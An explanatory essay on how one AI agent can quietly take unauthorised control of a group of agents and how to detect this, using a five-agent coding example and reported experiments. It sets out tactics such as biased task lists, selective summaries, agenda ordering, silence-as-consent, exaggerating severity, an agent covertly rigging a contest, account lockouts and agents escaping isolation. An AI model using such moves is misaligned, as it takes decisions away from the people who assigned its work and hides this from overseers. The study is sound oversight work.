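# How one AI agent can gain unauthorised control of a multi-agent system, and how to detect it

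## What does it mean for an agent to control a group without permission?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools and deciding for itself what to do next based on the results. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents that work in a shared setting and affect each other's work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, counts any channel between agents as a link, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both agents read from and write to. It found that in mid-2026 few organisations set out to build groups of cooperating agents. Groups still form when coding tools start extra agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and when agents that serve different people in one company work in the same documents and codebases.

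In such a group, one agent can come to direct the others, or to decide what gets through, although nobody gave it that role. It then has *de facto control*, which is the power to decide what a group does, whether or not any permission grants it. A *permission* is a right to act, such as the right to edit a file, that the system's software or its human operators have explicitly granted. *Role seizure* occurs when an agent takes a directing or blocking role that nobody with authority gave it.

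Many groups have an *orchestrator*, an agent that the designers have appointed to divide the job among specialised agents and combine their results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a hub with spokes, in which the specialists generally cannot see the whole task. It contrasts this with a swarm, in which no agent has central control and the members split the job among themselves.

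### Five agents and one codebase

In a hypothetical case, a company assigns five coding agents, A to E, to rebuild its booking website and appoints no orchestrator. All five have the same permissions. Each may change any file in the shared codebase, leave messages and files for the others on a shared board, and merge, which means adding finished changes to the version of the site that customers will use.

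On the first morning, B and C repair the same fault, each without knowing the other is doing so. A posts a list of open tasks on the board, with a name beside each, and keeps it up to date, which stops the duplicate work. Soon the others check the list before they start anything, and A begins to put the tasks in order. Then two careless merges break the payment page, so A adds a column headed "ready to merge" and ticks it after reading a change. Within days, B, C, D and E are waiting for the tick before they merge. D writes a faster search function and could merge it at any moment, but gets no tick and moves on to the next task on the list.

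Everything A did was a *procedural move*, an act that changes how a group works but needs no new permission, such as claiming a task, setting a deadline or defining a format. The permission settings were the same on the last day as on the first.

### Would the group have acted differently?

Perhaps A only keeps a useful list. To find out, we can ask whether the group would have acted differently if A had wanted something else. Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it acts in ways that tend to bring it about, whether or not it has an inner life.

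The political scientist Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman who gets the same drivers to turn left has some power over them. Dahl measured power as the probability of the response if A acts, minus its probability if A does not. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once the teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over that reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

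For a group of agents the comparison runs over what A wants:

control of A over outcome x = P(x, if A wants x) − P(x, if A wants something else)

Suppose the five agents must choose between two database libraries. If they adopt the first in nine runs out of ten when A favours it, and in one run out of ten when A favours the other, A's control over the choice is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they adopt it in nine runs out of ten either way, A's control is zero, however often A announced the final choice. An engineer can make this comparison by changing only A's instructions and running the group again, which is rarely possible with a group of people.

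The zero case matters because agents often share an underlying model and so tend to make the same choices. An agent working with four copies of itself will often get the outcome it wants. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, meaning the probability of getting what you want without trying. Keith Dowding built on Barry's distinction between luck and power to argue that some groups are "systematically lucky" without being powerful. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) disputes how far that goes. It argues that chance alone is a poor explanation when outcomes match someone's interests year after year, and that the powerful may have shaped what others believed, or what reached the agenda, long before anyone voted.

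Their objection means that the test has to start early enough to include any effect A had on the others' views. Suppose B to E all sincerely prefer the first library because A's task list described the second as "legacy option, low priority". Switching A's preference on the day of the decision would not change the result, so A would look merely lucky. The result would change if A's preference were switched before it wrote the list.

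Varying what A wants also works better than Dahl's own comparison between acting and not acting. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without being told. Dahl's comparison would miss his power because he gives no orders to take away. Abizadeh therefore asks whether the outcome would come about if the person favoured it, and for the godfather it would. Similarly, once coding agents B to E have learned which changes A leaves unticked, they could stop writing them, and A would keep the same control without any refusals appearing in the record. But if A's preferences then changed and the others went on serving the old ones, the test would correctly show no control, because they would be following a habit that A had started but could no longer steer.

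A single comparison can mislead when more agents support an outcome than it requires. Abizadeh imagines three people pushing a car that any two of them could move. No one person's push is necessary or sufficient, but each contributes to moving the car. Three reviewing agents under a two-approval rule are in the same position when all three approve. If one reviewer changed its mind, the merge would still go ahead. This shows that no single reviewer controlled that merge, but not that reviewers don't matter. Comparing many decisions, including ones where the other two reviewers disagree with each other, avoids this mistake.

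### Directing work and blocking it

By the end, A is both a coordinator and a gatekeeper. A *coordinator* is an agent that in practice assigns work to others, whether or not it was appointed to. A *gatekeeper* is an agent that must approve or relay a message, change or decision before it can go through. Designers often assign these roles separately. For example, *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a leader role, which splits a job into subgoals and assigns them, and a separate communication role, which sets message formats and enforces the gates between agents.

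A payment reviewer at a bank is a clear example of a gatekeeper. A case handler may request a payment to a client and the reviewer may approve it, but neither can pay alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its method, which looks for the smallest sets of participants able to bring about an outcome, where each set needs all its members. The reviewer belongs to every such set for the payment, which is a convenient formal mark of a gatekeeper. But the reviewer cannot start a payment, so someone who controls the reviewer's decision can block any payment but can only push one through if it has been requested.

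A coordinator may belong to none of these sets. B can write the login page whether or not A lists it, so A controls B's time only as long as B keeps following the list. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* ties power over an outcome to how far an agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. On that view, the two roles complement each other, because one starts work and the other stops it. When A had only the task list, D could have ignored it and merged the search function. Once the others wait for A's tick, A can both start the work and keep the result out.

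### Why the permission settings do not show who decides

Software permissions usually allow much more than the work requires. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes what the platform allows an agent to do from what the agent was assigned to do. Kanchi explains that the gap persists because organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but assign tasks hourly. For example, an account that can cancel any job in a project may belong to an agent responsible for one part of that project.

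Even if that gap were closed, an agent could still determine what happens to another agent's work without acting outside its own assignment. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each had an incident to resolve before a deadline and competed for a single slot, which went to the more severe incident. Kanchi tried two defences against agents that interfered with each other's incidents: a fixed rule, and a second model that judged each action in advance. Both blocked every attempt, but neither caught an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident and so took the slot from its rival.

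Chen and colleagues approached the same problem by working out which of 599 sensitive outcomes were possible in each of 13 configurations of three coding tools, and how many participants each outcome required. OpenCode's "Plan" mode bars its main agent from editing files directly, but it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary "Build" mode, each by a single participant, because the agent could still change files from the command line. Codex's "Full Access" mode added only two outcomes to the 597 already possible, but it raised the share that the assistant could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

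Chen and colleagues' method improves on reading the settings, but it would still miss A. It records what the rules allow, and they allow each of the five agents to merge alone, so all five would get the same score for merging. D's search function is stuck for a different reason, which economists have explained well.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have rights over a board that top executives may dominate, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at first. The superior studies them and learns what they are worth with probability E; the subordinate learns it with probability e. Learning costs both of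 them effort. A superior who knows picks her own favourite. A superior who does not know accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly might be worse and the two parties' interests overlap to some degree. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

(1 − E) × e

If the superior finds out for herself one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, even though the superior keeps the right to overrule every proposal. The superior decides 20% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither finds out and no project goes ahead.

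Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase a subordinate's share of real authority: an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, lenient rules, and several superiors instead of one. The last condition closely fits the five agents. B, C, D and E could each check A's ticks, but only the agent that checks loses time on its own task, while the whole group benefits. The superiors' effort to inform themselves (E in the model) therefore stays low. A reads every change, so its own effort (e) is close to 1. The company is in much the same position if its engineers learn about the project from A's list.

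In the model, though, the overlap of interests is given, and the superior can rely on it when she accepts a proposal. In a group of agents, it may be that nobody has checked whether interests overlap. B to E defer to A because its work with a task list was useful for some days, which is weak evidence of what A will favour once the choices get harder.

### Orchestrators, elected leaders, hijackers and colluders

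An appointed orchestrator may do exactly what A does at every tick, but it has a mandate from the designers. The counterfactual test cannot detect a mandate, so someone has to look up what the designers decided. An orchestrator can also exceed its mandate. If the company had appointed A to divide the work and A had then started deciding what customers see, only the second role would be a seizure.

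Elections are less clear-cut. If the designers built in a vote, the winner is authorised. If agents B to E decide on their own to hold a vote and let A approve merges, A has their consent, but they had no authority to assign that role, just as four clerks can't elect a fifth to sign the company's cheques. Under the definition used here, this is still role seizure, though a fairly benign kind.

When an outsider hijacks an agent, usually by planting instructions in text that the agent reads, control comes from outside the group. The test shows this because changing A's original instructions doesn't alter what the group does, but changing the planted text does. In a related failure, which Reid and colleagues list as the "confused deputy", an agent that lacks a permission persuades an agent that has it to act on its behalf. This can happen in a single exchange and create no lasting role.

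Collusion involves several agents acting together in a way the rules forbid, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high. When the agents are equals, none of them directs the others. The closest term to role seizure in Reid and colleagues' glossary is "substrate capture", in which some agents gain disproportionate influence over the shared medium or its working rules, so that the medium comes to reflect their interests. Substrate capture also covers whole marketplaces and groups of agents, while role seizure concerns one agent and the role it holds.

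Persuasion and useful coordination are the hardest to distinguish from control, since A's rise involved plenty of both. If A argues that the first library is faster, and B runs the comparison and agrees, A has persuaded B. If the agents follow A's list because it saves them duplicate work, and drop it when it stops doing so, that is useful coordination. Control begins when the agents go along with A's choice and would have gone along just as easily with a different one.

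### Intent and concealment

An agent can meet these definitions without having planned to gain control, just as Dahl noted that his measure does not depend on the intent of the person it describes. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) describes how agents gradually leave their assigned roles over many turns, which it calls role drift. A message can be reasonable in context and still exercise authority that belongs to someone else, as when an agent appointed to verify results begins to plan the work. Role drift is one route to role seizure, and a likely one for an agent that is only trying to finish its task. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agent that became a key coordinator of others in the July 2026 OpenAI incident was trying to get a passing test score.

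An agent also doesn't need to hide its control. A posted its list where everyone could read it, and B to E know they are waiting for A's tick. A takeover is *quiet* when the people responsible for the system have not noticed it. In the example, the engineers see five agents with equal rights, a tidy board and a steady flow of merges. D's search function is not among those merges, and there is no error or refused request to show why.

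## Which ways of organising agents leave control open to be taken?

Agent A could take over the booking website because the company had appointed nobody to divide the work or check merges. Organising the same five agents differently would have given it fewer opportunities to do this, or different ones. Surveys usually classify multi-agent systems by who communicates with whom. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four patterns: one central agent directs the others, higher levels of agents direct lower ones, agents negotiate directly with each other, or all agents use a common pool of messages.

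To see where control lies, it helps more to follow a piece of work from the request to the finished result. Along the way, someone has to make most of these decisions:

| Decision | What it settles for the other agents |
|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Which parts exist, and what falls between them |
| Assigning the parts | Who works on what, and who waits |
| Relaying messages | What the others hear, and when |
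| Summarising | Which findings survive into the next step |
| Keeping memory | What the group treats as done or agreed |
| Merging results | Whose work reaches the final product |
| Allocating budget | How long each agent may run, and at what cost |
| Starting new agents | How many agents there are, and what instructions they begin with |

Suppose the company now wants customers to be able to cancel bookings and get refunds, but a person must approve any refund over $500.

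### An orchestrator and its workers

The request goes to the orchestrator, which splits it into a cancellation form, a refund calculation, a payment step and a confirmation email. It starts a worker for each part and writes the worker's instructions. When the workers report back, it condenses their reports, decides what needs redoing and merges the results. According to the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, the orchestrator also handles exceptions and tracks overall progress. One agent therefore makes almost every decision in the table. If it splits the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, all the work that follows suffers.

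The orchestrator can go beyond its assigned role without gaining any new power. If it leaves out the $500 condition when it instructs the payment worker, the worker will build a system that pays every refund automatically. The worker never saw the original request, so it has no reason to object. The orchestrator would then have decided who approves refunds, although the company asked it only to divide the work.

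Commercial coding tools use this pattern. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a mode that the AI company Anthropic added to its coding tool Claude Code in February 2026, in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) documents a far larger team at Anthropic, in which one lead and 999 helpers were assigned to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear. It gave no other guidance on how to organise, and the team finished in 28.7 hours.

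The lead in that system made fewer of the decisions than an ordinary orchestrator does. Helpers claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. Each helper could submit its own proofs to the main version, where an automatic grader checked them. The surrounding software tracked the time and sent the lead 19 reminders of how much was left. A lead with an odd preference could have assigned hundreds of helpers to one of the 60 statements to be proved and neglected another, but it would have struggled to get a false proof accepted.

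In Anthropic's first version of the project, published in September 2026, any agent could even split a statement into smaller ones. Dozens of agents worked from a shared graph that linked each statement to its pieces, and they could look up which pieces were ready to work on. A researcher also gave direction during that run.

### Layers of orchestrators

A larger job may need a second layer of coordinating agents. The orchestrator gives half of the refund feature to a lead for customer pages and half to a lead for payments, and each lead splits its half among its own workers. Yan and colleagues give MDAgents as an example of this pattern, where higher-level agents coordinate the specialists below them.

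The orchestrator and the workers communicate only through the leads in the middle, so the leads can control what passes in each direction. Information is also lost each time a message is summarised on the way up. If every summary keeps nine tenths of the points that would change a decision, an agent three summaries away receives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows less has to accept more of what her subordinates propose, so extra layers move real authority from the top to the middle.

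The payments lead can now drop the $500 condition, and the orchestrator may never find out. If a lead is also allowed to start its own workers, it can build the largest team in the system even when its assignment is small. The orchestrator will learn of this only if the lead reports it or the software counts the workers.

### A fixed sequence

Designers can instead fix the order in which agents work in advance. For example, one agent writes the refund rules, a second writes the code, a third tests it and a fourth publishes it. Software passes the work from each agent to the next, so no agent has to assign it and there is no coordinator role for one to take over. But each agent still decides what the next one has to work with.

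Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer with four agents in a row. The first forecasts demand, and it misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The second agent then places rush orders for enough material to make 105,000 units, and the inflated forecast goes on to the agent that plans production. The first agent made a mistake, but if it had wanted large orders, the same false figure would have produced them, because the later agents take the forecast as given. The forecaster would then have a great deal of control without instructing any other agent, if control is judged by whether the outcome follows what an agent wants.

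In mid-2026, some companies used short sequences of this kind to answer customers. A router agent reads the customer's question and hands it to a specialist agent. Reid and colleagues reported in 2026 that the specialist typically receives the whole original conversation, and that often only one agent is active at a time. With the whole conversation, the specialist doesn't depend on the router's summary. But the router still picks the specialist, and if it sends a refund request to the complaints agent, the customer may get an apology and no refund.

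### Peers on a shared board

In a group of peers, the refund request goes up on the shared board, but no agent is responsible for dividing it into tasks. Unless one takes this on, two agents may write the cancellation form while none writes the email. Copies of the same model are especially prone to this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a separate branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

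Agents working as peers can still complete large projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on a shared codebase without active human intervention. They produced a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run), which could build the core of the Linux operating system.

Anthropic tried a larger group on a task that is easier to divide. It gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a forum for coordinating. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were new and valid. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents using the same model, each assigned a particular section of code, found 21. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common.

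The gap between the group and the independent agents is smaller than it looks, because the group used 27 million tokens (the units in which models process text) and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Anthropic had also confined the independent agents to the core code, while about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw found.

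The 45 agents decided among themselves where to search, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic had the arbiter decide which findings counted. None of the 45 needed another's work to continue its own, so an agent that tried to take charge would have had little to withhold. Anthropic counted the flaws rather than who followed whose suggestions on the forum, so an agent could have steered the search without this appearing in the totals.

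A coordinator can offer or withhold more help when the agents depend on each other. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours, in which each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. Eighty agents on the older model Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 requests to merge changes and closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. An agent that offered to sort out such a queue would help the others, but it would also decide what went into the game. Agents on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files heavily and still merged most of their changes.

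Agents can also form groups of peers when their designers did not want them to. Wijk and colleagues report that in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to use a shared message board.

### Agents with different owners

Sometimes the agents have no common task. At the booking company, the finance department's agent may have instructions to keep payouts low, the customer service agent to close complaints quickly, and the IT agent to protect the payment server. Reid and colleagues (2025) call this a distributed task force, in which each agent has its own lasting job and the agents share limited resources. A refund request involves all three agents. The most important decisions are who may use the payment server, when, and under which rule.

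Without a rule for sharing a resource, agents can make it useless to everyone. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. If one agent proposed a workable queue, the others would probably accept it, along with whatever order of priority it set.

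In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. In many runs one agent won by force, for example by locking the others' accounts. Locking an account changes permissions, so anyone who checked the settings could see it.

In some runs with the model Claude Mythos 5, the agents settled ownership of the code by agreeing to a performance contest between the languages, so no agent needed to lock the others out. The agent assigned Rust had reasoned privately about proposing measures that would look neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the jobs their users had given them. Anthropic classed a run as a truce if all the agents agreed to the resolution, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended that way. A high rate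 of truces therefore doesn't rule out one agent getting exactly what it wanted.

Inside one company, a manager can overrule a result like this. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report distinguishes that situation from one where several organisations have agreed on common rules, and from open environments with no central authority. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Nobody would then have the authority to appoint a coordinator for the whole group. An agent that coordinates the group anyway can have the consent of some owners, but a mandate from all of them would require an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

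### The occupied hub and the vacant one

These arrangements leave two openings. In the first, an orchestrator, middle lead or router already makes decisions for other agents and can gain unauthorised control by exceeding that role. The flow of messages may look much the same afterwards, because the agent was already assigning work. To notice the difference, someone has to compare the agent's decisions with its remit.

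In a group of peers, no agent is assigned to coordinate. An agent that starts coordinating can gain control, and the others have good reason to welcome the coordination, as agents B to E welcomed A's task list. The flow of messages does change here, because more and more of them pass through that agent. But the agent has no assigned remit to compare its decisions with.

A single system can have both openings. Anthropic's team of 1,000 had a lead, but also a database where any helper could leave notes, and a helper whose notes everyone relied on could have become a second coordinator. Appointing a chief may also leave part of the role unfilled. In some of the game-building runs, Anthropic named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. In other runs it prescribed teams or told the agents to form their own. The choice of structure made little difference, and the games were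 bad in all three versions. Anthropic doesn't report how far the agents followed the CEO's assignments.

### Can agents fill the vacancy by choosing a leader?

Designers could close the second opening by having the group choose a leader in an orderly way, which may also make the group better off. In the simulations in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups with elected leaders achieved 55.4% more welfare on average than leaderless groups.

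*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reliably agree on a leader. It places 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each can send messages only to its immediate neighbours, and asks them to elect a single leader by any method they like. They have 2D + 1 rounds of messages, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents, so that news from one end of the network can reach the other. Each agent then answers yes or no to "Are you the leader?", and the group passes if exactly one agent answers yes.

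Random guessing does better at this than one might expect. If n agents exchange no messages and each answers yes with probability 1/n, the chance of exactly one yes is

n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

which comes to 42% for four agents and 38% for sixteen. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Haiku passed only 19% of the time, so their discussions left them worse off than guessing. Llama 4 Scout, at 38%, was about level with it. Most of the stronger models of early 2025 did well: Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 89% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Size was a serious obstacle, however. Grötschla and colleagues ran larger networks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had managed 69% in the small ones, and at 100 agents its success fell to nearly zero. The test also stops at the title, because the leader never has to lead anything.

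In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran elections with newer models, in groups of 9 to 25 agents drawn from up to five model families. In each round, every agent voted and messaged two others. To win, a candidate needed at least three quarters of the votes (19 of 25 in the largest groups) within 20 rounds. When labels showed each agent's model family, elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds as they did without labels, and groups of 12 and 25 elected a winner about 15% less often. The agents split into factions by label, even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colour names.

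In another version, the group answered difficult science questions, and the elected leader's answer became the group's answer. Groups with visible labels were right about 10% less often. So showing labels that had nothing to do with the candidates' competence made groups worse at choosing a leader.

Software can have agents elect a leader by vote instead of choosing one through discussion. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) presents Aegean, a system in which each agent has one vote per term and an agent becomes leader once enough agents have voted for it. If the group makes no progress, the agents move on to a new term and try again. The designers have authorised the winner to lead, but it hands out the task and starts each round of revision, so it is a hub and, like any hub, could exceed its authority.

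An agent can also end up with a special role in a group that was not electing anyone. In another of Grötschla and colleagues' tasks, four agents had to pick coordinators so that every link between two agents included at least one coordinator. All four could talk to each other, so the right answer was three coordinators, and three of the agents had worked this out and agreed on it. In the last round of messages, the fourth, named Jeremy, wrongly told the others that all links ran through it and proposed itself as "the sole coordinator". Two agents accepted this, although it contradicted what they had established. The third, Danielle, noticed the contradiction and kept to the old plan, in which Danielle was not a coordinator, so Jeremy ended up as the only one.

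## By what moves can an agent become coordinator or gatekeeper?

Jeremy became the only coordinator by sending one message in the last round, when nobody had time to answer. In a group that works together for days, the others can object to such a message, ignore it or propose someone else. An agent that wants to stay coordinator needs the others to keep accepting it in that role.

The same question arose in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups tried to have no leaders and rejected formal structure on principle. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) argued that any group that stays together for some time acquires a structure anyway, and can only choose whether to make it explicit. If it doesn't, the rules for making decisions are "known only to a few". These few were usually friends who consulted each other first because they already talked to each other,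 and Freeman did not think they had plotted to take over. A newcomer could tell who ran the group by noticing whose approval the others sought before a decision.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that hierarchies formed among agents that began without assigned roles. The paper covers more than 25,000 runs, with 4 to 256 agents and eight different models. A group can therefore have an agent at the top even when no designer put one there, though this finding doesn't show whether that agent could have changed what the group did.

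An agent can get there through ordinary procedural moves. Each solves a real problem for the other agents, which is why they accept it.

### Handing out tasks and claiming ownership

Suppose the five agents on the booking website have five tasks and no list of who does what, and each picks a task at random. The chance that they all pick different tasks is 5!/5⁵ = 120/3,125, or about 4%. On average they cover 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.4 of the five. If A posts a list that assigns each agent a different task, and everyone follows it, they cover all five.

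There are 120 such lists, and if the agents are equally able, every one of them works. The others therefore have good reason to follow whichever list appears first and little reason to argue about its contents. If A wants to keep E away from the payment code, it can pick any of the 96 lists that do so, and E cannot tell that A chose one of them on purpose.

Claiming ownership gives an agent a veto. A writes on the board that it owns the payment module and that others should ask before editing it. The other agents agree because two agents who edit the same file can undo each other's work, and because they have plenty of other work to do. How much power A gains depends on how many tasks involve the file. Almost every part of the refund feature touches the payment module, so owning it gives A much more power than owning the website footer, which hardly any task touches.

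Such claims tend to become entrenched. In a shorter version of the essay, which the *International Socialist Review* printed in 2001, Freeman warned that a responsibility one person holds for too long comes to look like that person's "property". She also warned about members who monopolise something the group needs, such as a printing press owned by a member's husband. Agents have claimed shared resources in a similar way. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, they used words such as "owner", "HOLD" and "VETO", according to Wijk and colleagues.

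### Keeping the only full record

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that restarts may remember nothing from before. A single file that lists what the group has finished and agreed on saves everyone a lot of reading. If agent A keeps that file, the others come to A to find out what they decided. A can then settle a dispute by recording only one side's version, or let a decision lapse by leaving it out.

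This power depends on nobody else having a full record. If every message stays on the shared board, D can look up what the group agreed, but it probably will only if it already suspects a mistake.

### Summarising for the others

When five agents each read the other four's reports, the group does 20 readings. If agent A reads the other four reports and the others read only A's summary, the group does eight. With 100 agents, the totals are 9,900 and 198, so large groups gain much more from a summary.

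B, C and E also depend more on A's summary. For example, D reports that its new search function is twice as fast and needs a small change to the database. A's summary says that D's search function needs a database change. This is true, but it omits the speed gain, so B, C and E learn only about the drawback.

The psychologist Kurt Lewin called someone in A's position a "gatekeeper" in his work on what families eat. His *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* drew on interviews with 107 housewives in a midwestern American town in 1942. He reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so explaining what they eat requires finding out how food gets there. It comes through channels such as shops, gardens and home canning, and at each step someone decides whether it goes further. In all the groups Lewin studied, the wife controlled every channel except gardening.

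But her family also influenced her decisions. When the women were asked what they cooked only when their husbands were home, 39% mentioned meat. Children controlled no channel, but they influenced the shopping by refusing to eat what they were served. A gatekeeper may therefore be serving someone else's preferences. If A includes in its summaries only what the company's engineers like to read, the engineers partly control what B to E learn, even if they never send an instruction.

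Lewin also noticed that the pressures on an item change once it passes a gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a piece of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her careful not to waste it. Agents could behave similarly. D has to convince A to give the faster search a line in the summary. Once C has read that line and built a page around the new search, C has its own reason to defend it, so a small choice by the summariser can become hard to reverse.

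However, people and agents can get around most gates. Lewin expected families to eat in restaurants more often when cooking at home became difficult. Similarly, if D can post its full report on the board and the others read it there, A's summary loses most of its influence over them.

### Defining formats and names

Agent A asks every agent to report in a fixed form that lists the task, its status ("done" or "blocked") and the files changed. The others agree because such reports are quick to read. Once most of them use the form, an agent that writes differently risks being overlooked.

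Suppose E finishes its part of the refund feature but thinks the feature breaks the company's rule about refunds over $500. The form has no space for doubts about the task itself, so E writes "done". The name A gives a problem can also affect whether C raises it with the company. C will probably fix a missing cancellation fee at once if A lists it as a "bug", but is more likely to ask the company first if A lists it as a "pricing decision".

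E never made its objection, so nobody rejected it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) introduced the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The paper criticised researchers who studied power only by watching people make decisions.

*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) criticises the term for not separating issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a general bias keeps out. This distinction matters for agents. A may have left out a space for doubts simply because the status forms in its training data rarely had one, and B, C or D, running on the same model, might have written an identical form. If the form stays the same when an engineer changes A's preference about refunds, A is not using it to control the outcome, although E's objection is still lost.

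### Ordering the agenda

Three of the agents have to choose between three payment providers, X, Y and Z. They rank them as follows:

- B prefers X to Y, and Y to Z.
- C prefers Y to Z, and Z to X.
- D prefers Z to X, and X to Y.

B, C and D vote on two providers at a time. The loser drops out, and the winner runs against the third. X beats Y because B and D prefer it. Y beats Z with the votes of B and C, and Z beats X with the votes of C and D. Each result is two to one, and no provider beats both of the others.

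A has no vote, but it proposes the order:

| First vote | Winner | Held back | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Y | Y |

The provider held back until last always wins. Each provider beats one rival and loses to the other. The winner of the first vote has already beaten the only rival it can beat, so it loses to the provider still waiting.

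A can therefore decide which provider is chosen. By the test used for the database libraries, its control over the choice is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. Every agent still votes for what it prefers, and every count is correct. The others accept the order A proposes because someone has to propose one and it looks like a formality.

Voters who think ahead can upset this plan. Suppose A puts X against Y first, hoping for Z. B can see that X would then lose to Z, which B likes least, while Y would beat Z. So B votes for Y in the first round despite preferring X, C votes for Y as well, and Y wins overall. A can still get Z, but it has to know that the voters will think ahead. It then puts Y against Z first and holds back X for the final. C now sees that Y would lose to X in the final, so it votes with D for Z, which then beats X.

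A does need a circle in the group's preferences. If D ranked Y above X, Y would beat both rivals and win in any order. When three voters each rank three options at random, a circle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18. Agents running on the same model often want the same thing, so circles should be rarer among them. Circles seem more likely among agents that serve different owners.

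*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), by Charles Plott and Michael Levine, concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. Plott and Levine did not know how wide that range was, or exactly why the method worked. They had come across the problem as members of a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and of which types.

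As Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) point out, an agenda setter cannot dictate a policy if each of her proposals needs a majority, though how much this constrains her is less obvious. In the example, this requirement hardly constrains A, because each provider would win a majority vote against one of its rivals.

An agent can also influence what the group does without a vote, by setting the order of its tasks. If the group has time for only seven of ten tasks, whoever sorts the list decides which three are left undone.

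### Treating silence as consent

Agent A posts a message saying it will merge the new refund page at two o'clock unless someone objects. The others put up with this because waiting for four replies would delay everyone, and most proposals are harmless.

Suppose B, C, D and E would each object to A's proposal if they read the message in time. If each has a 30% chance of reading it in time, the probability that nobody objects and the proposal passes is 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%. If the proposal needed approval from even one of them, it would always fail. A can improve its chances by posting while the others are in the middle of long tasks. If that reduces each agent's chance of reading the message in time to 10%, the proposal passes with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

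A long run of unopposed proposals can also occur when the proposer has no control over the others. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. All of them pass, but he has no power over Congress, because he has fitted his demands to what it would accept. Similarly, A may have learned to propose only what B to E want.

### Choosing who joins

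Starting a new agent usually requires permission, which an orchestrator or lead may already have. An agent without that permission can still suggest additions, invite agents to the board and brief them when they arrive. The other agents accept this help because it is useful and someone has to tell the newcomers what is going on.

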